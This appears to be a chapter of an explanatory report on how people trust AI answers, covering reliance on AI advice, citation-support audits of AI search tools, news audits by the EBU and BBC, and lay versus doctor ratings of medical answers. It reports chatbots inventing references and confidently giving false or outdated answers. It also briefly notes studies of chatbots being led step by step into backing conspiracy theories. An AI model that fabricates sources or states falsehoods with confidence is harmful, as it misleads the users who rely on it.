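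People who are good at a task seem more likely to rely too little on AI advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. One strong team relied on the AI too little, and one weak team relied on it too much. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors judging tutoring decisions were more likely than online participants to answer wrongly when the AI's suggestion was correct, in three of the ways the study presented it. Expertise can help people catch errors, but it can also make them more inclined to defend their own answers.

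### When each error dominates

The break-even formula lets us compare experiments that used models of different accuracy. The table also includes *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), in which people saw a model's two most likely answers. If a model were more accurate than the figure in the last column, people who responded to advice in the same way would reject correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

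| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues, one-sided arguments | 74% | 58% | 69% |
| Mishra and colleagues, all groups | 72% | 61% | 69% |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment, when consulted | 93% | 80% | 92% |

The first three figures are close together, although the tasks were very different. The figure from Shaw and Nave's experiment is much higher, probably in part because it covers only people who chose to ask for help, and such people are more likely to need it and accept it. Ordinary chatbot users also choose to ask, so their figure may be closer to 92% than to 70%, although the tempting wrong answers in that experiment probably raised its figure.

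Overreliance is therefore probably the more common error when people ask about things they can't judge and the model is often wrong, as with the film questions. Underreliance is probably more common when the model is nearly always right and people have their own opinions. Many current models fall between these cases. On the hard factual questions in the previous section, about 96% of Gemini 4 Argon's definite answers were correct, which is above every figure in the table. The share was 79% for Claude Opus 5.5. If people treated Claude's answers the way the car buyers treated GPT-5.1's, they would reject correct answers more often than they accepted wrong ones. The opposite would be true if they treated them the way the puzzle solvers treated their chatbot's.

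## Do citations and links show that an answer is supported?

The people in the previous section who asked an AI about films had no good way to find out that its answers were wrong. Someone who asks an AI search tool when a grant closes can usually check the answer, because it comes with links. But a link helps only if someone opens it and the page contains what the sentence citing it says. Researchers call the second condition citation support.

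### How an answer gets its links

AI search tools, also called generative search engines, typically run the user's question through an ordinary search engine first. They then pass the question and the pages it finds to a language model, which writes an answer and adds links after its sentences. The model is supposed to draw on those pages, but it can also include things it learned in training. According to Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute that studies AI, readers can't easily tell how much of an answer came from the pages and how much came from training.

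Links can also be added after the answer is written. For an experiment on trust, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*) had ChatGPT write each answer, then searched Google for pages that matched it and attached the top results. A chatbot can also write references without searching, and may then make up a title or an author.

Some chatbots give references only on request. *Trust, truth and transparency*, a 2026 study of nine chatbots' answers about surgery, found that four always gave references unprompted, four never did, and Google's Gemini left them out once. All nine gave them when asked.

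### How a citation can fail

A working link to a real page that doesn't contain the claim is harder to notice than a dead link. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) gives an example in which an AI search tool stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system. The NASA page it cited reported only that researchers had used the telescope to confirm such a planet for the first time.

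Some cited pages support only part of a sentence. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) includes a Google AI summary that recommended a vaccine booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26. The article the summary cited recommended the booster for a much wider range of ages.

A link may also lead to a copy of an article on another site. The publisher then loses credit and readers, but the copy may support the claim as well as the original. *Prompt matters*, a 2024 study of chatbots' medical answers, describes a case in which the link leads to the wrong page but that page still contains the information.

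*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the user wants to do. A source can exist and support the claim but still be inadequate for the user's purpose. Another summary that Li and Aral collected listed higher spending and lower taxes among the ways governments fight inflation, but the article it cited was about how governments fight deflation.

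### Precision and recall

Liu and colleagues defined two measures of citation quality:

$$\text{citation recall}=\frac{\text{statements fully supported by their citations}}{\text{all statements about the world}}$$

$$\text{citation precision}=\frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

They treated each sentence as one statement. A citation counts towards precision if it supports the whole sentence. A citation that supports only part of the sentence also counts if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

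Suppose a chatbot writes four sentences about a grant, with five links:

| Sentence | What the linked pages contain | Supported? | Links that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications close on Friday. | One confirms it; one is about another grant | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The award is $50,000 and open to charities. | One confirms the amount, the other who can apply | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Applicants need two referees. | One mentions referees but not how many | No | 0 of 1 |
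| Decisions take six weeks. | No link | No | None |

Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. Both measures are needed because a tool could get perfect precision by citing one page correctly in a long answer and leaving everything else without a source. Neither measures accuracy, since a sentence can match its cited page and still be false because the page is wrong, and a sentence with no link can be true.

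### The first large audit

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues ran 1,450 queries on each of four AI search tools. The queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Thirty-four trained workers compared the answers with the cited pages and rated how useful each answer seemed, from 1 to 5.

| | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
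|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

On average, citations fully supported about half the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations didn't support the sentence they were attached to. YouChat, which often gave no citations, greatly lowers the average share of fully supported sentences, which is 65% for the other three tools. That share also depended on the question. It was 63.4% for Google searches with a short factual answer, but 44.3% for the Oxford essay questions, which no single web page is likely to answer.

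The tools with the least precise citations seemed the most useful. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived usefulness, and conclude that answers that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. But the four pairs of averages in their table give exactly that correlation, so it appears to be based on four data points. It compares products, so it doesn't show that if one Perplexity answer seems more useful than another, its citations are likely to be worse. The average usefulness scores also differ by less than a third of a point.

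Their explanation for the pattern is still plausible. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of the pages it cited, which makes a citation likely to support its sentence but doesn't make the sentence relevant to the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. A tool that departs further from its pages can write a more relevant answer, but its citations are less likely to support what it says.

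### Audits from 2025 and 2026

A later test used a different task. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools extracts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. In Grok 3's responses to the 200 queries, 154 citations led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses.

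These results are bad, partly because the Tow Center chose extracts that an ordinary Google search would trace to the source within its first three results. But they don't show that 60% of the citations in a normal answer are wrong, because few people ask a chatbot to trace an extract, some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, and the testers ran each query only once. The test measured whether a tool could find a known article, while Liu and colleagues measured whether pages supported the sentences citing them.

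SourceCheckup, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tested whether the sources that language models cited supported the medical statements in their answers. According to the summary in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, answers with working links were not always fully supported, even when the model had retrieved documents before writing. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC also found sourcing faults when they audited AI answers about news.

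When models write academic references, the first problem is often whether the references are real. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a 2026 study, checked ChatGPT-5's references on orthopaedic guidelines against PubMed, a database of medical research. Only 49.34% were correct in every detail. The researchers call this an upper bound on reliability because they didn't test whether the cited articles supported the claims. However, they counted even small typing errors as failures, and a reference with a wrong page number can still lead to an article that supports the claim. The share of usable references could therefore be higher or lower than 49%.

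*GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models on references in 40 areas of computer science. References with more recent publication dates were more likely to be invented, and 98.75% of those dated 2025 were. A likely reason is that the models had seen few papers from that year in training. Invented citations filed by lawyers have also caused trouble in court.

Chatbots were also unreliable at checking references. The researchers gave the same 13 models web search and 100 references to check, half of them genuine. On average, the models classified 38% correctly, while guessing would have scored about 50%. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56% only by rejecting nearly everything, including all 50 bad references and 88% of the genuine ones.

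None of these audits covers the leading models of late 2026, so today's failure rates may be lower. The audits also count different things, so comparing earlier figures with later ones can't show whether citations are improving.

### What links do to trust

Links raise trust a little, and bad links seem to raise it almost as much as good ones. Li and Aral tested this in March and April 2024 with 4,927 Americans, who each read nine answers from Google's AI summaries on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Some saw the answers with links and others saw the same text without them. They rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score out of 7.

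Links raised the score by 0.09 points. The effect looks highly significant in the main analysis, but that analysis treats each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine people. When the researchers randomly reshuffled people among the groups, a difference that large occurred about 3% of the time, which is moderate evidence that links had an effect.

Li and Aral also replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that links raise trust even when they are incorrect or hallucinated. This somewhat overstates their result, because they spoiled only one link per answer and left any others alone. The estimate for irrelevant links is also so imprecise that such a link could have cancelled the whole gain in trust from links. The evidence is better for broken links, and there was no sign that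 people noticed them. Participants spent more time and clicked more on the first answer they saw, but a bad link in that answer made no significant difference to their trust.

Ding and colleagues went further and, for some participants, replaced all the links with citations from earlier participants' questions. For the others, the citations were search results for the answer. Each of the 303 participants typed in ten questions of their own and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers. Average trust was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant.

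After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the researchers found that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but that the gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. The remaining gain of about 0.13 is small compared with the margin of error, so the experiment provides good evidence that citations raise trust, but only weak evidence that random ones do.

The 0.27 drop is hard to explain, though. Participants could see where a citation led only by moving the mouse over its number, and they did this for just 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. In the other answers, random and relevant citations looked the same. The answers whose random citations people did check had an average rating of 7.55, about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. If people checked a tenth of the answers with random citations, those lower ratings could reduce the group's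 average by only about 0.06. Much of the drop may therefore reflect chance differences between the two groups, of 87 and 110 people, and random citations may have raised ratings more than the estimate suggests.

People gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people check answers they distrust, but the experiment can't show whether doubt led to checking or checking led to doubt. Participants who discovered a random citation didn't trust the chatbot less on later questions. They seem to have treated it as a fault in one answer, although it was good evidence that the tool's citations didn't indicate whether its answers were supported.

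### How often people open the links

Moving a mouse over a citation number shows only a web address, so people have to open the link to check a claim. Outside the laboratory, they rarely do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports on the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to be tracked. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits.

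Google users clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often when there was a summary (26% compared with 16%). The summaries may not have caused all of these differences. Google shows them more often for long searches and for questions, and someone who asks a question may need only a short answer, whether or not AI writes it.

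The 1% is also approximate. Pew reran the March searches in April to find out which ones produced summaries, so some people may have seen something different in March. It recorded only the first three links in each summary, which would miss some clicks. But if a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted any click on it as a click on the summary, which could overcount them. Even with these errors, clicks on summary links were probably rare.

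Survey answers give much higher figures. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a British study by the polling company Ipsos, in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI summary and 37% for Google's AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot. The Association of Online Publishers, whose members lose income when readers don't click, commissioned the study, and Reeves presents the findings on its behalf.

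The 34% from Ipsos reflects what people said they would do, while the 1% from Pew reflects what people did on each visit. A person who opens a link in one of every fifty answers could truthfully claim to use the links. The two studies also took place in different countries, and Google's summaries may have changed between them. Pew's figure is the better guide to how often people catch a bad citation, but even it is too high, because a click may only mean that someone wanted to read more.

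Professionals may be more careful. Family doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, a 2026 study in the United States and the Netherlands, described checking a chatbot's references and feeling reassured by them. But they mainly described checking how reliable the source was and what methods it used. A doctor who sees that a link leads to a respected journal still doesn't know whether the source supports the chatbot's statement.

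Ordinary readers also seem to judge answers by the name of the source. *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) reports that in the same Ipsos study of 1,000 people, trust in an AI answer was above 90% when it cited a news brand that the person completely trusted, about 25% when they had no view of the brand, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it. This finding is convenient for publishers, but it fits the experiments. Relying on a source's reputation is reasonable if the answer reflects what the source published, but otherwise readers extend their trust in the source to a claim it never made.

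### When a citation is evidence

A citation is evidence that an answer is right only if right answers have citations more often than wrong ones do. In the language of probability,

$$\frac{P(R\mid C)}{P(W\mid C)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(W)}\times\frac{P(C\mid R)}{P(C\mid W)}$$

Here $R$ means that the answer is right, $W$ that it is wrong, and $C$ that it has a citation. The left side is the odds that an answer with a citation is right. The first fraction on the right is the odds before taking the citation into account, and the second is the rate of citations among right answers divided by the rate among wrong ones. If a tool puts links on every answer, the second fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Links may still be a reason to trust one tool more than another, if searching makes its answers more accurate, but their presence can't help anyone pick out its errors. Most readers don't open the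 links, so they can use them only as a cue, not as evidence that the answer is supported.

Opening the link can greatly change how confident a reader should be in an answer. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and the cited page supports 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones (some pages are wrong too). A reader who finds support on the page can raise their confidence from 80% to 95%, and one who doesn't should lower it to 33%. Checking helps less if the tool tends to cite pages that contain the same mistake as its answer.

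A link could also be useful unopened if the tool included one only when a page supported the sentence, because a missing link would then be a warning. The tools of 2023 were far from this, since about a quarter of their citations did not support their sentences. Tools could also show the relevant passage next to the answer, so that readers don't have to open a link. But readers can ignore a passage as easily as a link, as some of Si and colleagues' participants seem to have done when a wrong explanation from ChatGPT appeared beside it.

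## Does trust in AI answers about news fit what audits find?

News is one of the few subjects on which researchers have both audited chatbots' answers on a large scale and surveyed the public about them. On 22 October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, released an audit led by the BBC, and the BBC published a survey of British audiences. The EBU concluded that people's confidence in AI was misplaced. That may be true, but the two studies measured things too different to establish it.

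### How journalists graded the answers

For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries questioned the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages in May and June 2025. ChatGPT was then running GPT-4o and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash, both since replaced by newer models. All the broadcasters used the same 30 core questions, chosen from ones audiences had asked, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?". Some added questions about local news. They asked 3,113 questions in all, but the main results come from 2,709 answers to the core questions.

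Journalists from each broadcaster graded the answers on five criteria:

- whether the facts and direct quotations were accurate
- whether the cited sources supported the claims
- whether the answer kept opinion apart from fact
- whether it added a point of view that the broadcaster's own report didn't contain
- whether it gave a non-expert enough context

For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An answer counts towards the headline figure if it got "significant issues" on at least one of the five criteria.

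An answer could therefore fail without containing a false statement. Giving no sources counted as a sourcing fault, so even a correct and complete answer could get the worst grade. Each question also began with a request such as "Use DW sources where possible" (DW is a German broadcaster), which few ordinary users would add. This gave the assistants another way to make mistakes. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Gemini who the Pope was, Gemini gave the wrong name and suggested searching NOS's websites for articles about him.

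### What the journalists found

Of the answers, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had some issue. Sourcing issues were significant in 31% of answers, accuracy issues in 20% and lack of context in 14%.

| | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant issue | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% |
| Significant sourcing issue | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%. Gemini's answers lacked support more often than the others', but its facts were about as accurate. All four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of answers.

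Many of the factual errors were out-of-date information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current Pope, although he had died in April. Copilot made the same mistake in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Copilot answered a question about bird flu by saying that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Direct quotes also had significant problems in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained them, including words that nobody seems to have said.

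Accuracy also depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. A reader with well-calibrated trust would trust the World Cup answer much more than the earthquake one, but the assistants gave little help in telling which answers to trust. They declined to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions, and the broadcasters complained that they sounded confident throughout. Two NASA astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station after setting out on an eight-day mission, but when the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called the idea a misconception and suggested that the user might have got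 it from science fiction.

### What British audiences said

BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025) is based on a May 2025 online survey of 2,000 people in Britain aged 16 to 75 and on workshops with 36 others. Just over a third of adults, and half of those under 35, said they "trust AI to produce accurate summaries of information". The EBU's foreword gives these as the shares who "completely trust" AI, and puts the figure for under-35s at "almost half". The study's wording doesn't include "completely", which would imply much stronger trust, and it refers to information in general rather than news.

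Of the people asked, 84% said that a factual error in an AI summary would have a major impact on their trust. The figure was 81% for opinion presented as fact, 76% for faulty sourcing, and 73% for opinions that the AI had added.

In an experiment within the survey, half of the participants saw an AI-generated news summary, and the other half saw one with a note saying that journalists had checked it and found errors. Once people knew about the errors, the share who disagreed with the statement "I trust Gen AI to summarise news for me" rose by 11 percentage points, and 45% said they would be less likely to ask AI about news in future. An 11-point rise is much smaller than one might expect from the 84%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since people who already distrusted AI summaries couldn't add to the rise, but people may well overestimate how strongly they would react. In the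 workshops, some participants said they would be more careful, then went back to skimming when a later summary looked clean and cited familiar names. One man admitted that "most of us skim and don't notice small errors".

Every summary in the experiment contained a real error, including those without a note, so lower trust in these summaries was appropriate. But the experiment can't show whether the same note would also have lowered trust in accurate ones.

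People blamed the news organisations as well as the AI. When asked who was at fault for an error, 20% chose the technology, 18% the company that provides it and 13% the news provider named in the summary. In a separate question, 35% agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. As the previous section described, citing a trusted news brand makes readers more inclined to believe an AI answer, and the brand then seems to share the blame when the answer is wrong.

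### Trust in 2026

More people now get news from chatbots, though they are still a minority. The *Digital News Report 2026*, from the Reuters Institute (2026) at Oxford University, draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 1% called AI their main source of news. In Britain, a survey by the regulator Ofcom found that one in five people use AI to access news, according to Ponsford (2026) in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, though the two surveys may define use differently.

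Only 20% of people in the 48 markets trusted news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was 44% among people who used chatbots for news and 17% among everyone else. The low overall figure therefore mostly reflects the views of people who don't use chatbots for news and have little experience of how accurate chatbots are.

A second Reuters Institute survey, from August and September 2026, found much higher trust. It covered nine countries, with about 2,000 people in each (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026, *Generative AI and News Report 2026*). Simon's article on the results, *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026), reports that 72% of those who used AI for news trusted the answers. The two surveys covered different sets of countries and probably asked different questions. The first figure is for trust in "news from AI chatbots"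 as a category, and the second is for trust in answers people had asked for themselves. A gap of 28 points between two surveys from the same institute in the same year is a good reason not to treat either figure as the level of trust in AI news.

People who trust chatbots are more likely to start using them, so high trust among users doesn't mean that they have found the answers reliable. Simon reports that 64% named faster and easier answers as a reason for using AI, while 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Of the respondents, 57% had seen AI-generated answers in a search engine during the previous week, often without having looked for them. Trust among people who choose to ask a chatbot about the news may not predict well how these readers react.

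### Has accuracy improved?

The BBC ran a smaller audit in December 2024, which can be compared with its share of the 2025 answers. Answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and problems with telling opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. Significant accuracy issues fell less, from 31% to 25%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. But the first round used paid versions of at least three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which may have hidden some of the progress.

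Two other organisations have published error rates for news. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are spreading online. NewsGuard (2025) reported that the rate rose sharply in a year, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a somewhat lower rate for January 2026. Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, put 3,136 prompts to each of four chatbots and published the results in May 2026. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, AI judges graded the answers after adjustments that brought them to 86% agreement with a panel of experts.

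| Audit | Date | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, first round | December 2024 | Significant accuracy issue | 31% |
| BBC, second round | May–June 2025 | Significant accuracy issue | 25% |
| NewsGuard | August 2024 | Repeated a false claim | 18% |
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | Repeated a false claim | 35% |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | Repeated a false claim | More than 28% |
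| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | At least one factual error | About 30% |

The EBU also quotes NewsGuard's finding that chatbots failed to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025. False replies rose from 18% to 35% over that year and, if all the remaining replies rejected the false claim, correct ones rose from 51% to 65%. Both rose because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer, so the figures don't show that they had less knowledge in 2025 than in 2024. Readers were still worse off in one respect, because the false share of the replies that gave an answer rose from 26% to 35%.

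Error rates differed widely among the models in Forum AI's average. It found factual errors in 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. ChatGPT seems to have improved, since the EBU's journalists had found significant accuracy issues in about a fifth of its answers a year earlier, and Forum AI counted even small errors, such as a share price off by a few dollars. But the two audits used different questions and graders, and an AI judge may miss errors that a journalist would catch. Good sources did not guarantee correct answers, since Claude had the best average score for source quality despite its 41% error rate.

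Models still make major errors about breaking news. From February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims just before it published its own articles on them. In five months it recorded 39 major errors. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and one version of Gemini accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the count doesn't give an error rate, and the claims had already fooled people.

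OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested the models through an interface for software developers, which ordinary users don't see. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date, which was true of two of the three. It also retested the claims on the Gemini website and reported that Gemini consistently debunked them. But by then Full Fact's articles were online, and several models in the trial had corrected their answers once they could find them. Google's retest therefore doesn't show what Gemini's users would have read on the first day.

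Full Fact also runs a benchmark that repeats the same questions every day. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks and 22 questions about British public life, from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact staff scored the answers on factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But models repeatedly presented old information as current, and rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Someone who had checked several of these answers and found them right could easily miss that a rule given in another had changed the week before.

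Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes three studies in which chatbots could get the facts right and still lend support to conspiracy theories, particularly when questioners led them on gradually or sympathetically. These studies are more about how well chatbots resist manipulation than how they answer ordinary questions.

On balance, sourcing and the handling of opinion have improved since 2024, and at least one major chatbot has probably become more accurate about news. The table has no error rates for the models of late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the EBU audit with them.

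### Why 45% is not an error rate

The 20% for accuracy is closer to an error rate than the 45% is, so it is the better figure to compare with the third of British adults who trust AI summaries. The 45% includes answers with no links or too little context, which don't necessarily misrepresent anything, although the headline of the EBU's 2025 press release, that AI assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time", suggests that nearly half of what the assistants report is false.

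Even the 20% counts answers, not statements. If an answer contains $n$ statements, and each has the same independent chance $e$ of being seriously wrong, then

$$\text{share of answers with at least one serious error}=1-(1-e)^n$$

If each answer contains ten statements and errors occur independently, an error rate of 2.2% per statement is enough to put an error in 20% of answers. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true rate per statement could be higher, but a reader who believes that most sentences in an AI summary are right may be correct even if one summary in five has a serious mistake. An audit's error rate also depends on its mix of questions. It would have been much lower if all the questions were like the one about the World Cup, and higher if they were all about developing stories.

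The survey measures the share of people who say they trust AI, which can't show whether their trust matches its accuracy. Even if everyone in Britain correctly believed that 80% of summaries have no serious factual error, the survey could find that nobody trusts AI or that everyone does, depending on whether people expect a source they "trust" to be right 90% of the time or 70%. One could even use the published figures to argue that people trust AI too little, because about 80% of the answers had no significant accuracy issue and only about a third of adults said they trust AI.

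The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because they lose visitors when people get their news from a chatbot. They used the audit to call for tighter regulation and more control over how AI companies use their work. Their journalists graded the answers, which often cited the broadcasters' own reports. Some of the complaints are about fine distinctions. For example, the Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected that ChatGPT had described a French politician as lacking "experience" when the source suggested a lack of "preparation".

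This is a reason to be cautious about where the journalists drew the line between "some" and "significant", but the audit is still useful. Naming a dead man as Pope is a mistake by any standard, and journalists are well placed to notice when someone misreports their work. General hostility to AI wouldn't explain why Gemini did so much worse than the others on sourcing but about the same on accuracy. Forum AI, which isn't a publisher, also found factual errors in about 30% of answers, though its business benefits from showing that models need evaluation.

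### Measuring both on the same answers

To find out whether readers trust AI answers about news too much, researchers would have to ask them about answers that someone has also graded for accuracy. The researchers could collect a few hundred chatbot answers to people's real questions, without telling the chatbots which sources to use. Graders who didn't work for a publisher or an AI company would mark the serious factual errors without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. At least two people would grade each answer, so the researchers could report how often graders agreed. For breaking news, graders would need to judge an answer by what was known when the chatbot wrote it.

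A representative sample of the public would then read the answers and estimate the chance that each one had no serious errors. The researchers could use those estimates to calculate calibration error and AUC separately for developing stories and settled facts. Ideally, they would let some participants open the links and search the web, and record how many did.

The BBC and Ipsos came fairly close to such a study. About 1,000 of their participants read a faulty summary without any warning. If others had read an accurate one, and everyone had rated how likely their summary was to be correct, the survey would have shown whether people could tell the difference.

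## How well does trust in medical answers track their accuracy?

In medicine, researchers have asked laypeople to judge answers that doctors had already graded. This comes closer than the news surveys to measuring trust and accuracy on the same material. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested answers from GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

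### Lay readers

The researchers had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. Four doctors then said whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high accuracy if at least two doctors said "yes" and none said "no". 56% of the answers were high accuracy and 44% were low.

Next, 96 people each read ten questions with one answer apiece. The answers were drawn at random from 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 written by doctors. Participants didn't know who had written each answer, and they rated it as if they were the patient. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 5, except in the first row.

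| | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would look for more information | 3.65 | 3.88 | 3.94 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

People judged 95% of the more accurate AI answers valid, but also 87% of the low-accuracy ones. That gives an AUC of 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. At these rates, they would have judged 91% of all 150 answers valid, and about 42% of those would have been low-accuracy.

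The doctors' grades probably make readers' judgment look worse than it was. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" counted as low accuracy, although no doctor had called it wrong. The graders also knew the answers came from AI. Three of them later graded the HealthTap doctors' answers too, and scored the AI answers significantly lower. Six other doctors who didn't know the source scored the two kinds about the same. Some answers may therefore have ended up in the low-accuracy group because the graders knew an AI had written them. Still, an AUC of 0.54 is at the bottom of the range that Palod and colleagues found with exam problems, where the right answers were not in doubt.

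Shekar and colleagues emphasise that people rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. Those ratings may have been reasonable, because some of the doctors' answers were poor. When someone who had had headaches since a brain injury asked how to get a diagnosis, the doctor mostly repeated the question and advised seeing another doctor, while GPT-3 explained which examinations and scans are used. In other cases the doctor was much more helpful. Asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, the doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. GPT-3 replied that surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. Readers found the AI answers easier to understand, whatever their accuracy.

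The evidence about what people would do is weaker. Differences in willingness to follow the advice, look for more information or seek medical attention were not statistically significant, and the participants were only imagining that they had the problem. According to the article, low-accuracy answers could lead people to seek unnecessary care, but seeing a doctor is often a sensible response to a doubtful answer.

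*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found a similar difference between lay and expert readers in a small test of newer chatbots. Five doctors and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written the way patients ask them. The doctors saw clear differences between the three and rated ChatGPT the most accurate and least likely to cause harm. The laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally. However, the doctors flagged almost no hallucinations, so a favourable view of every chatbot may have been roughly right. For Gemini, laypeople also put more trust in the answers that doctors rated as more accurate. This suggests they could partly tell which answers were better, though ten readers are too few to settle it.

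Other tests have found many more bad answers. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports on one in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic".

### When patients describe their own symptoms

Reading an answer to someone else's question is easier than getting a good answer to one's own. A patient has to decide which symptoms to mention. The chatbot may then suggest several possible conditions, and the patient has to pick one or decide how urgently to see a doctor. If each step can go wrong, the chance of ending up with the right condition is

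$$P(\text{right condition})=s\times m\times k$$

where $s$ is the chance that the patient gives enough information, $m$ is the chance that the model then includes the right condition among its suggestions, and $k$ is the chance that the patient picks it. With invented figures of 80%, 95% and 50%, the result is 38%. A test that gave the model a complete description would measure only $m$, and would make the chatbot look 95% accurate.

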